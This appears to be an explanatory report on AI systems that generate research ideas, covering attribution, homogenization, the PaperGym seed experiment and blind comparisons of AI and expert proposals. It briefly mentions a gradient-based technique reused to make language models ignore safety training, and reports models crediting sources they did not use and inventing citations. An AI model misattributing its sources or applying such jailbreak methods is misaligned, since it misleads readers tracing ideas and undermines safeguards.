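# AI-Generated Research Ideas: Their Effects on Scientists, Research Directions and Credit

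## What do people worry about when AI proposes research ideas?

Research ideation is the stage at which someone proposes questions, hypotheses and methods, before anyone does the research. Computers have had a small part in it for half a century. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) traces the ambition to automate research back to 1970s programs that worked out chemical structures or looked for mathematical proofs, each confined to one narrow task. Newer systems take a topic in almost any field and return written proposals, often built from mechanisms that other people have already published.

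AI-generated research ideas arrived while scientists were adopting AI tools of all kinds. In a 2025 worldwide survey of researchers cited by Aiken (2026), 58% used AI in their work, up from 37% in 2024, though this counts any use of AI, not just generating ideas. Both the people who build idea-generating systems and the people who use them have worries about the ideas, and most of these worries concern how the systems work.

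### Models, agents and the making of an idea

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. During training, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. The trained model responds to a request, or prompt, by producing text piece by piece. Reasoning models are language models trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search the web, read files or run code, then use the results to choose the next step, with little human direction.

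What scientists do at the ideation stage is harder to describe. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing a problem, connecting findings that might be relevant, designing a mechanism and checking the result against prior work. The problem is usually something that existing methods cannot do or that existing findings do not explain. Researchers then filter their candidate ideas, since most turn out to be old, unworkable or dull, and revise when an idea clashes with an earlier paper.

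Many good ideas come from applying an existing technique to a new problem. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (Choi and Song, 2026) gives the example of a technique for fooling image-recognition systems, which follows a model's gradients to find an input that misleads it. The technique was later used to make language models ignore their safety training. The philosopher Margaret Boden called this joining of existing concepts combinatorial creativity. She distinguished it from exploratory creativity, which is a structured search within a known space of ideas, and from transformational creativity, which changes the space. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the methods then in use and placed nearly all of them at the combinatorial or exploratory level. This matters for credit because an idea that combines existing work owes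 something to the people who did that work.

### The main kinds of ideation system

The simplest method is direct prompting. A person gives the model a topic, perhaps with a few papers, asks for ideas and filters the results. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, classify most existing approaches as direct prompting and note that these usually lack an explicit objective that steers the model toward any particular quality.

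Other systems ground their ideas in the literature through retrieval, searching a collection for items relevant to a problem and adding them to the model's input. Liu and colleagues' InsightPro condenses 256,227 AI papers into 53,301 "insights" (findings and mechanisms, with the conditions under which they hold) and 51,858 open or once-open problems, each linked to its source papers. An agent reads these, drafts an idea and must then search for close prior work using at least three differently worded queries. Choi and Song's PaperGym gives a model seeds as raw material for new ideas. Each seed is a short summary of one paper's problem and mechanism, and a chosen collection of seeds is called a seed library.

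InsightPro scored higher than adapted versions of earlier systems on novelty and importance across 38 research domains, but the scores came from LLM judges, which are language models that rate or rank ideas in place of human experts. There is reason to discount such scores, because automated evaluators agreed only weakly with experts in Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, which collected ratings from 6,749 scientists on AI ideas derived from their own preprints.

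A third design divides the labour among several agents. In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), one agent proposes hypotheses, another maps them to keep the set varied, a third criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a fourth runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and gain or lose rating points, as chess players do. Further agents refine and combine the winners. Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data. Researchers then decide what to test. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes a case in which researchers tried the system's suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia on four lines of cancer cells. One compound, KIRA6, worked best against a single line and less well against two others, which makes it worth following up but still well short of a treatment.

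Some agents also run the experiments. The AI Scientist, built by Yamada and colleagues, grows an archive of ideas, discards those too close to papers it finds through the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, writes and runs the code, and drafts the manuscript. The team sent three of its papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which. One paper averaged 6.33, above the workshop's usual bar for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The result was modest even then, because people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Robin, a biology system from the research organisation FutureHouse, follows a similar process but leaves the lab work to people. It proposes a hypothesis and an experiment, analyses the data that the researchers bring back,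 and suggests what to try next.

By late 2026 AI could do much more in research than suggest ideas. It had solved open problems in mathematics, and some AI companies' proofs had drawn accusations of scooping academics, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. On 23 September Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology by a system of 950 agents running its model Claude, which MITテクノロジーレビュー, the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, discusses in *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. By November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models), according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. OpenAI's agents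 contributed less to developing ideas than to carrying them out. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 report, says that people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share reflects what researchers chose to delegate, which may be less than the agents could have done.

### Trained-in knowledge and retrieved documents

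An ideation system can draw on knowledge the model absorbed during training and on documents the system looks up and shows the model while it works. Trained-in knowledge is spread across the model's parameters, with no label linking a method to the paper it came from, and it stops at the date when the training text ends. The system has the titles of retrieved documents, so it can list them.

Credit is much easier to assign when an idea borrows from a retrieved paper, because a reader can open the paper and compare. Developers can also have the system keep a provenance record, a log of which sources an idea drew on and what it took from each. There is no such record for knowledge the model learned in training. Asking the model where an idea came from is unreliable, because models produce plausible references that are wrong. Yamada and colleagues list inaccurate citations among the common failures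 of their own system. Even when a model retrieves papers, it interprets them using what it learned in training, so part of the resulting idea may come from a paper that isn't in the log.

Bias in a retrieval library is also far easier to audit than bias in a model's training data. Anyone with access to the library can inspect what it contains, and it takes a minute to establish that InsightPro covers AI research from 2016 to 2026 and little else. But retrieval introduces its own distortion, because searching by similarity returns passages close to the question. Shahhosseini and colleagues report studies in which better retrieval made the output less diverse because the models relied too heavily on the retrieved passages.

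### How science assigns credit

Scientists earn posts, grants and prizes largely through credit for ideas. One of the three main ways they assign it is priority, the credit for being first. By custom, priority goes to whoever publishes first, even if someone else reached the same result independently at about the same time. This custom leads to disputes, such as the one over calculus. Newton began working on calculus in 1666, but Leibniz published first, and Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarising Newton's unpublished work. Historians now think the two men developed calculus independently.

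Authors cite the earlier work that supplied a method or a claim so that readers can trace it. Employers and funders often count citations, so a missing one harms the researcher whose work was used. Authorship identifies who is responsible for the work as a whole. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) argues that AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the agents did and answer questions about the result. Being responsible for the work does not mean that those scientists had the idea, and the argument does not settle who did.

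Idea plagiarism means presenting another person's method or concept as new without credit. It can happen without copying any of the original wording, so software that compares wording can miss it. Between human authors, a dispute often depends on whether the accused had seen the earlier work. AI makes that test unreliable, because the model may have been trained on the earlier paper even if the scientist who used the model had never heard of it.

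### The worries

Choi and Song warn that AI could produce ideas without attribution, displace human brainstorming, concentrate research in fewer directions, and pick up biases from the seed library. Yamada and colleagues add that scientists could lose their jobs, that AI could lead to unethical or dangerous experiments, and that a flood of papers could overwhelm peer review.

Displacement is AI taking over idea generation that people would otherwise have done. A system returns dozens of candidate ideas in the time a person needs for one, so researchers would drift from composing ideas to choosing among them, and beginners would get less of the reading and failed attempts that teach them what a good problem looks like. *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily (光明日报), reports examples of both. The economist Zhu Chen's agents produced 79 candidate questions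 in 14 runs, 87% of which met basic conditions such as having the necessary variables in the data. The environmental researcher Yang Pingjian has students who stopped reading English-language papers carefully once they had AI. These examples come from individual research groups. In a broader survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes, 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In laboratory fields, AI may therefore be adding to that backlog more than it replaces anyone's thinking, though the survey recruited through online panels and probably included too many frequent AI users.

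If many groups asked the same few models similar questions and received similar answers, research directions would concentrate. This loss of variety across a group is called homogenization. It can occur even if each idea is good, which makes it hard to notice from inside one laboratory. Its extent seems to depend on the model. Evans found that models without reasoning converged on similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. Developers can also narrow the range by choosing what to reward. Li and Jacobson trained a network on nearly three million preprints to predict a paper's citations over five years from its title, abstract and date, then built a pipeline that uses such impact predictions to guide new ideas. An LLM judge rated the guided ideas more impactful than unguided ones by four to three. If many laboratories adopted such a tool, their work would lean toward ideas that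 resemble past successes.

AI systems can inherit bias without anyone intending it, because ideas made from published papers reproduce the gaps in the published record. Journals have long preferred positive findings, which may be one reason no model in Evans's study spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the conjecture that an effect is absent. The human scientists did so more freely. Some subjects are also covered more than others. Li and Jacobson acknowledge that their collection overrepresents computer science, mathematics and physics, and a system that learns from it will cover those fields best.

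Scientists can use another person's idea without knowing it when a model restates the core of that person's method in new words and gives no source. Luan Hao, a professor of cybersecurity at Xi'an Jiaotong University, told Guangming Daily that a suggestion may look original even though someone else had already made it and the model had merely absorbed it. The AI Scientist and InsightPro include novelty checks to catch such cases, but a literature search finds only published work, and only if the query resembles the author's description of it.

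The last worry is that AI-generated research ideas could lead to harm, whether deliberate or accidental. Research and tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual-use. A system that can suggest compounds to protect cells might also suggest compounds to destroy them, and it can supply specialist knowledge that the user may lack. Google DeepMind had Co-Scientist tested for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research, then added classifiers, which are programs that flag unethical research goals and help withhold unsafe information. An agent could also cause harm that nobody intended by carrying out a hazardous experiment it designed itself. The AI Scientist runs its experiments only on computers, but Yamada and colleagues expect the same approach to extend to automated chemistry laboratories.

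## How does an AI system build a research idea from a library of papers?

Choi and Song released PaperGym in May 2026 to test an assumption behind many ideation systems, that a model devises better methods when it sees well-chosen papers from other fields. PaperGym turns published machine-learning papers into seeds, searches for seeds that might help with a given problem, and has a language model compose a method from them and list the seeds it used. As a control, Choi and Song also gave the same model randomly chosen seeds. *PaperGym* (2026), a later paper on generating research plans, describes a different system with the same name.

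### Turning papers into seeds

The library holds 1,167 seeds from 446 papers, an average of about 2.6 per paper. The papers appeared at major conferences between 2017 and 2025 and cover seven fields of machine learning: language, computer vision, models that combine media such as text and images, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), search and recommendation, speech, and robotics. The sampling target was 107 papers for language but only 47 for robotics.

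The language model GPT-5 makes the seeds by working as an agent in a sealed-off computing environment that contains one paper. It can open the text, search it for a phrase or run other commands. It can also go back to find the name of an algorithm or the value of a setting, and check its draft against the text, whereas a model that reads a paper once and summarises it tends to produce something vague.

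An LLM judge scored the seeds on specificity and grounding. A seed needs at least eight concrete technical details to earn the top specificity score of five. For grounding, every detail must have an equivalent in the paper, and a hallucinated detail drops the score to the minimum. Giving the agent these tools made the seeds more specific, which matters because the model that later composes a method receives the seeds but not the papers.

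### Searching in seven vocabularies

Researchers in different fields often describe the same problem in different words. For example, a roboticist may have a camera and a force sensor that produce readings at different rates, while a statistician may have hospital records with gaps. Both have irregular data, but a search worded for one field may miss the other's papers. PaperGym therefore has GPT-5 rewrite the problem in the vocabulary of each of the seven fields.

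A second model, called an embedding model, converts each version of the problem and each seed into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system can then measure how close a version p is to a seed s by their cosine similarity:

cos(p, s) = (p · s) / (‖p‖ × ‖s‖)

The numerator, p · s, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If we picture each list as an arrow, the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. PaperGym keeps the three nearest seeds for each of the seven versions, 21 in all. Each search takes at most one seed per paper, so a single paper can't fill all three places.

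GPT-5 then receives the problem and the 21 seeds. Each seed comes with the version of the problem that was used to find it, as a hint about why the seed might be relevant. GPT-5 writes a method and an "inspired_by" list of the seeds it used and what it borrowed from each.

### From a problem to a method with named sources

One test problem was how to extend masked prediction to graphs (networks of linked items), time series, and sensors that report at different rates. Masked prediction, which is standard for text, trains a model by hiding part of its input and having it fill in the gap.

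GPT-5 proposed STAMM, a four-stage training recipe, in 74 seconds at a cost of seven cents. The first stage converts each kind of data into a common format that one model can read. The second hides parts of the data, such as a whole cluster of linked items in a graph or a stretch of time in a series. In the third stage, the model learns to tell the real hidden value from plausible fakes. The fourth adds rules about timing and about which datasets to train on. The inspired_by list contains ten seeds from eight papers in five fields.

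| Field | Seeds | What STAMM borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Combined media | 4 | One shared model fed by light adapters; hiding whole segments at once; training on many tasks through instructions; choosing data by its usefulness and how fast repetition wears it out |
| Computer vision | 2 | Reading an opening stretch in both directions and then predicting forward; separate layers for making predictions |
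| Language | 1 | Learning by telling real values from fakes |
| Robotics | 1 | A continuous internal state for sensors that report at different rates |
| Speech | 2 | Keeping attention in time order; links between parallel streams of data |

Choi and Song single out the robotics seed as the most distinctive borrowing. It comes from Singh, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale Sensor Fusion and Continuous Control with Neural CDEs*, who worked on robots whose cameras might deliver 30 frames a second while their force sensors deliver 500 readings. The usual approach cuts such data into fixed windows of time. Singh's team instead gave the robot a single internal state, z, that changes continuously as the readings, x, come in:

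dz = f(z) dx

In a neural controlled differential equation (Neural CDE), the network learns a function f of the current state that determines how much each small change in the readings changes that state. A Neural CDE can take readings whenever they arrive, and STAMM uses one to merge irregular sensor streams.

But the technique did not originate in robotics, and Singh and colleagues cite earlier work for it. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series* (Kidger, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for the kind of data that STAMM is supposed to handle. The technique seems to come from a distant field partly because of how the library labels its seeds. Choi and Song concede that the judge's literature search missed an active line of work applying such models to irregular time series, and they claim novelty only relative to the work the search found.

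The inspired_by list misdescribes what STAMM took from one of the speech seeds. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal representations of spoken questions with those of the same questions in writing. The closest matches followed a nearly steady path, with later sounds matching later words, a pattern that had emerged spontaneously in training. STAMM turns this observation into a rule that encourages the model's attention to move forward in time, but the list describes the rule itself as borrowed from the paper. An inspired_by list can therefore name a real and relevant paper and still be wrong about who contributed what, which limits its value as evidence.

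For comparison, GPT-5 also worked on the problem without any seeds, and proposed a method built entirely from standard masked-prediction techniques. The judge rated STAMM as more novel but preferred the plainer method on validity (whether the mechanism plausibly addresses the problem) and coherence. It criticized STAMM for leaving unclear how the Neural CDE's output feeds into the rest of the system and where the fakes in the third stage would come from, both of which anyone building STAMM would have to settle.

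### Cross-field seeds against random ones

The full experiment covered 30 problems. For each, GPT-5 wrote one method with no seeds, one with seeds from the problem's own field, one with the 21 cross-field seeds and one with 21 seeds drawn at random from the whole library. The prompt for the last method labelled the seeds as random, which removed any reason to look for a logic behind the selection. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared the cross-field method with each of the others, with the two methods in random order.

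| Cross-field seeds compared with | Novelty wins | Novelty losses | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seeds | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Same-field seeds | 20 (67%) | 9 (30%) | 1 | 0.06 |
| Random seeds | 14 (47%) | 16 (53%) | 0 | 0.86 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of the judge's verdicts were a coin toss. None of the three differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 30 problems and no ties, one side would have to win at least 21 to reach that threshold. The comparison with same-field seeds is the most suggestive because it fell one win short. Chance could easily have produced the lead over no seeds.

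Any gain in novelty may also have come with lower validity and coherence. The methods written without seeds beat the cross-field ones on validity 15 to 6, with nine ties (p = 0.08). Average coherence was 3.63 out of 5 with no seeds, 3.47 with same-field seeds, and 3.33 with either cross-field or random seeds. This fits the judge's complaints about STAMM, since parts from five fields need more work to fit together.

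PaperGym rewrites the problem seven times and searches the library for each version, but this produced no measurable gain in novelty over choosing seeds at random. The targeted, cross-field seeds won on 14 of 30 problems. That result is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 30% to 65%, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. Choi and Song also tried sending weak drafts back to GPT-5 with the judge's criticisms. Cross-field and random seeds then won 15 problems each, but nearly every draft had passed at the first attempt, so few were revised.

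Choi and Song conclude that ideation systems benefit from diverse seeds but don't yet reliably exploit the reasons for retrieving particular ones. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first. Every head-to-head comparison included the cross-field seeds, so none compared random seeds directly with no seeds. In separate scoring, novelty averaged 4.13 out of 5 with random seeds and 3.97 without seeds, a small gap on a scale where most methods scored 4. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that careful selection helped, and only slightly more reason to think that using any seeds did.

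One LLM judge gave all of these verdicts, and no human experts checked them. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) found that a small change to the prompt can alter such a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs it compares. The definition of validity used for these verdicts also left out whether a method was feasible or would work in practice. Under that definition, nearly every method in all four conditions scored a perfect 5.

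### Why random seeds might do as well

One possible explanation is that the search was not very good at finding useful seeds. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,300 research problems from 26 fields. For each problem, they identified a paper on another topic whose idea the original researchers had applied to it, and mixed that paper with 150 decoys that looked relevant but could not help. The best of eleven search tools placed the right paper in its top ten for only 26% of the problems. Random ordering would do so for about 7%, and the average tool did about twice as well as that.

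If PaperGym's search has the same weakness, its targeted seeds were only loosely targeted. However, Jung and colleagues chose decoys that would fool a search tool, and they did not test PaperGym's method of rewriting the problem for each field, which might help. Their results also suggest that the weakness can be fixed. A language model that read and ranked the candidates put the right paper in the top ten 81% of the time, and extra training raised one of the search tools to 70%. Repeating the PaperGym experiment with one of these better searches would test much more fairly whether targeting matters.

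Another explanation is that unfamiliar material of any kind pushes a model away from its most probable answers. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports that models asked for lists gave more varied answers when a random word or sentence was added to the prompt. Adding more random words did not increase the variety significantly further. If this explanation is right, the content of PaperGym's random seeds would hardly matter. But listing varied items is very different from designing a research method, and the experiments did not test whether adding random text produces new ideas.

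Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 people and seven language models to devise features for everyday products. Some had to take ideas from a random source, such as a cactus for a backpack, while others started from a need that existing products did not meet. About a thousand human raters scored the results. Random sources made people's ideas more original but had no overall effect on the models' ideas. The two best models did benefit in roughly the half of the pairings where the source was most remote from the product.

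The distance between a seed and the problem may therefore matter more than PaperGym could show. Its seven fields all belong to machine learning and share much of their mathematics and many techniques. A seed from speech recognition is fairly close to a problem about time series, whether it is found by search or drawn at random. With a library that included chemistry or economics, searched and random seeds might give different results, and either could do better.

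How a system uses a distant source also seems to matter. In *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), InciteResearch, a purpose-built system, and a plainly prompted model both wrote proposals from human inspirations. When the inspirations came from unrelated fields instead of related ones, InciteResearch's average novelty score rose from 4.17 to 4.33, while the plainly prompted model's fell from 3.89 to 3.45. PaperGym composes each method in a single pass, which may give GPT-5 too little chance to work out how a mechanism from a distant source fits.

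Other developers report larger benefits from targeted search. *Idea-Catalyst*, a system that analyses a problem's unresolved challenges before looking to other fields, scored 21% higher on novelty than a baseline called Guided Dual. That comparison doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from choosing the right fields, which a random control like the one in PaperGym would measure.

The choice of papers may also affect the variety of ideas, which PaperGym could not measure because it produced only one method per problem in each condition. In a study of 45,000 machine-learning ideas, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of choosing eight papers to show a model. Average quality and novelty differed only modestly between them, but the range of ideas changed more. For four of the five, pooling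 the ideas from different sets of papers gave 10% to 18% more variety than using no papers.

### Credited seeds that the method did not use

Targeted cross-field seeds and random seeds differed most clearly in the inspired_by lists. For each credited seed, the judge checked whether removing the borrowed element would change the method. It found at least one credited but unused seed in 1 of the 30 problems with cross-field seeds and in 8 of the 30 with random seeds.

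The two conditions used the same 30 problems, so the appropriate test looks only at the problems where their results differed. There were seven, and in all of them the unused credit appeared only with random seeds. If the two conditions were equally likely to produce the unused credit, a result this one-sided would have a probability of about 0.016. This was the only comparison between cross-field and random seeds to reach statistical significance, although it depends on the same LLM judge as the others.

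Targeted search thus made the credits more reliable, though it did not make the methods measurably more novel. When GPT-5 was given random seeds unrelated to the problem, it was more likely to credit some that contributed nothing. These empty credits were occasional, and the average integration score for credited seeds differed little, at 2.79 with cross-field seeds and 2.73 with random ones on a scale from 1 to 3. An empty credit does little direct harm to the scientist whose paper is listed, but it misleads readers trying to trace an idea, and a long list of sources may look more scrupulous than it is.

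Choi and Song warn of wider risks, including ideas without attribution and inherited bias. The inspired_by list partly addresses the lack of attribution. The seed library could pass on bias because all its seeds come from papers at major machine-learning conferences, so it contains nothing from work that appeared only in journals or that reviewers rejected.

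## Is AI replacing researchers as the source of ideas?

People who say that AI is displacing researchers may mean that AI supplies a growing share of the ideas scientists pursue, or that researchers who rely on AI lose the ability to come up with ideas themselves. Or they may mean that fewer people will want to become or remain researchers once a machine can do the part they enjoy. These can happen separately. A mathematician might get half her lemmas (the smaller results that make up a proof) from a model and still be as good as ever at coming up with her own, while a student who has never used a model might leave the field because of what AI can do.

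The evidence on the quality of AI ideas is much better than the evidence on how they affect researchers' skills and careers. Careful experiments have tested the quality of AI ideas, though with models that are now old, and in several results from 2026 the main idea came from AI. The evidence on skills and careers is mostly researchers' self-reports.

### Expert and AI proposals in 2024

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large blind comparison of human and AI research ideas. It covered only new prompting methods, which are ways of wording or sequencing a language model's instructions to improve its performance. Si, Yang and Hashimoto chose this narrow area because a researcher can test such a method within months and without much hardware. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, including factual accuracy, bias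 and coding. Each was paid $300 and had a chance of a $1,000 bonus. An AI agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics in the same proportions.

For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas using some of those papers as context, and discarded near-duplicates. The model then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and the agent submitted those with the most wins. Si also picked 49 ideas from the agent's output by hand, to see how good the results could be if a person made the selection. Only 17 of those were ideas the agent had also selected.

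All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small test, experts then did no better than chance at telling AI proposals from human ones. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Expert ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the agent | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
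|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead on novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues analysed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The lead on excitement was less robust, since it was not significant in the analysis by idea for the ideas that the agent chose itself. The differences in feasibility could be due to chance.

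The study did not quite compare AI with experts at their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, so it was middling by their own standards. The agent, meanwhile, submitted the top-ranked ideas from a pool of thousands. Reviewers also disagreed a good deal. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were best and worst 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

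Only about 200 ideas in each set of 4,000 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer the longer the agent ran, so an agent like this could not replace a research community simply by running longer. The sameness of AI ideas is also a problem in itself. A high novelty score doesn't prove that an idea is new, only that the reviewer didn't recognise it. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal was not novel.

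### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out proposals from the earlier study, 19 from experts and 24 from AI, to see what results they produced. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without learning its source. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the method. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the ideas' sources.

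| Average score out of 10 | Expert ideas: as proposals | Expert ideas: carried out | AI ideas: as proposals | AI ideas: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the expert ideas on every measure. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on every measure, but none of those differences is significant when the analysis uses one score per idea. The experiment therefore showed that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals, but it did not establish whether the experts' ideas were better.

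Some of the drop in the AI ideas' scores may be due to chance, since unusually high or low scores tend to move toward the average when the same thing is scored again. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for effectiveness as proposals, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 expert ideas had started a little below their own group's average of 5.10. Measured from the full groups' averages, the AI ideas still fell by about 1.4 points and the expert ideas by about 0.3, so chance can't explain most of the AI ideas' drop.

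Reviewers of proposals often said they expected the method to work. Reviewers of finished papers could see when it had barely beaten a simple alternative or cost too much to run. The plans in AI proposals also fit the budget less well than those in expert proposals. Reviewers praised one AI proposal for planning to have native speakers of several languages rate the output, but the researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save money. Researchers replaced human evaluation this way for six AI ideas and no expert ideas, though leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

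On displacement, the 2025 results showed that AI could produce proposals that impressed experts, but that someone then needed about a hundred hours to find out which were good. However, these results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and concerned prompting methods, a small part of one field. They are best treated as history, and little can be inferred from them about the models of late 2026.

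### Ideas that came from AI in 2026

In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Martin Hairer as saying he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blog's writer agreed but added that this could change fast, since a few months earlier he would have said that AI had not yet proved a new theorem.

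An internal OpenAI model has disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning", that nine outside mathematicians had verified the model's proof. It is hard to describe this as carrying out somebody else's idea, because mathematicians had known the question for eighty years but lacked an idea for answering it.

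The clearest statement of who contributed what comes from a November paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. It gives a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness and its running time is proportional to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had sought for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson related in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that the three described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they had verified, simplified and clarified the work. Researchers normally gain by claiming ideas for themselves, so this statement is more believable than it would be from the company that sells the model.

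The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less clear evidence about where ideas come from, because it was a collaboration and outsiders cannot easily tell who contributed which ideas. According to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about six weeks working with Claude on a formal proof of a more general statement that implies the hypothesis. The proof runs to some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Lean users confirmed that it passes, but mathematicians did not yet understand why it works. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050.

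Hairer's remark was fair when he made it, but it no longer describes mathematics. Whether it describes other fields is harder to judge. A proof checker can show whether a mathematical idea works, often within days, whereas in most of science someone has to run an experiment. In an example from Guangming Daily, Google DeepMind's AI predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 380,000 of them as stable, but experiments had confirmed fewer than 0.2%. An economist who had looked through nearly all of the 200 or more AI-generated papers released by a University of Zurich team told the newspaper that very few of the topics were worth pursuing and that most were at the level of a beginning graduate student. He knew that AI had written them, though, and knowing this can affect a reader's judgement, which is why Si and colleagues hid the source of each idea in their experiments.

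The best measurements of how much agents do in a working laboratory come from AI research itself. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, as Udinmwen reported, but researchers thought of those tasks and assigned them. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a researcher worked, though very little of it was high-level planning. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

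### How large is AI's share?

None of this shows what percentage of research ideas come from AI. Surveys usually ask researchers about their use of AI rather than the source of their ideas. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the 1,260 social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026 had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The 80% figure counts someone who checks grammar with a chatbot the same as someone who gets all her hypotheses from one. A doctoral student in chemistry told Guangming Daily that his group used AI almost 100% of the time, beginning with the choice of topic, but that doesn't show how many of the topics came from AI.

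Researchers may not know whether AI is the source of their ideas. In an autumn 2026 survey, one young mathematician rated AI as at least as helpful as an advisor but found it hard to say whether an idea came from the model or had occurred to them during the conversation. There may be no precise share of such ideas that can be attributed to AI.

The share of ideas that come from AI would not measure displacement, because AI can add ideas without replacing human ones. The conjecture resolved in May had been open for eighty years and might have stayed open for many more, so AI probably added something there that people would not soon have produced. But AI does displace researchers when it finishes a problem that someone is halfway through. Another respondent to the same survey had watched collaborators lose papers to concurrent AI work.

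### Does relying on AI make people worse at having ideas?

The argument that AI erodes researchers' skills is that they learn from failed attempts. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey described building intuition by studying earlier attempts on a problem and finding what had stopped them. The respondent compared a finished proof from a model to a sound bridge between two peaks for someone who had never touched the valley walls. If ideas come from that intuition, a researcher who always relies on finished proofs should have fewer ideas.

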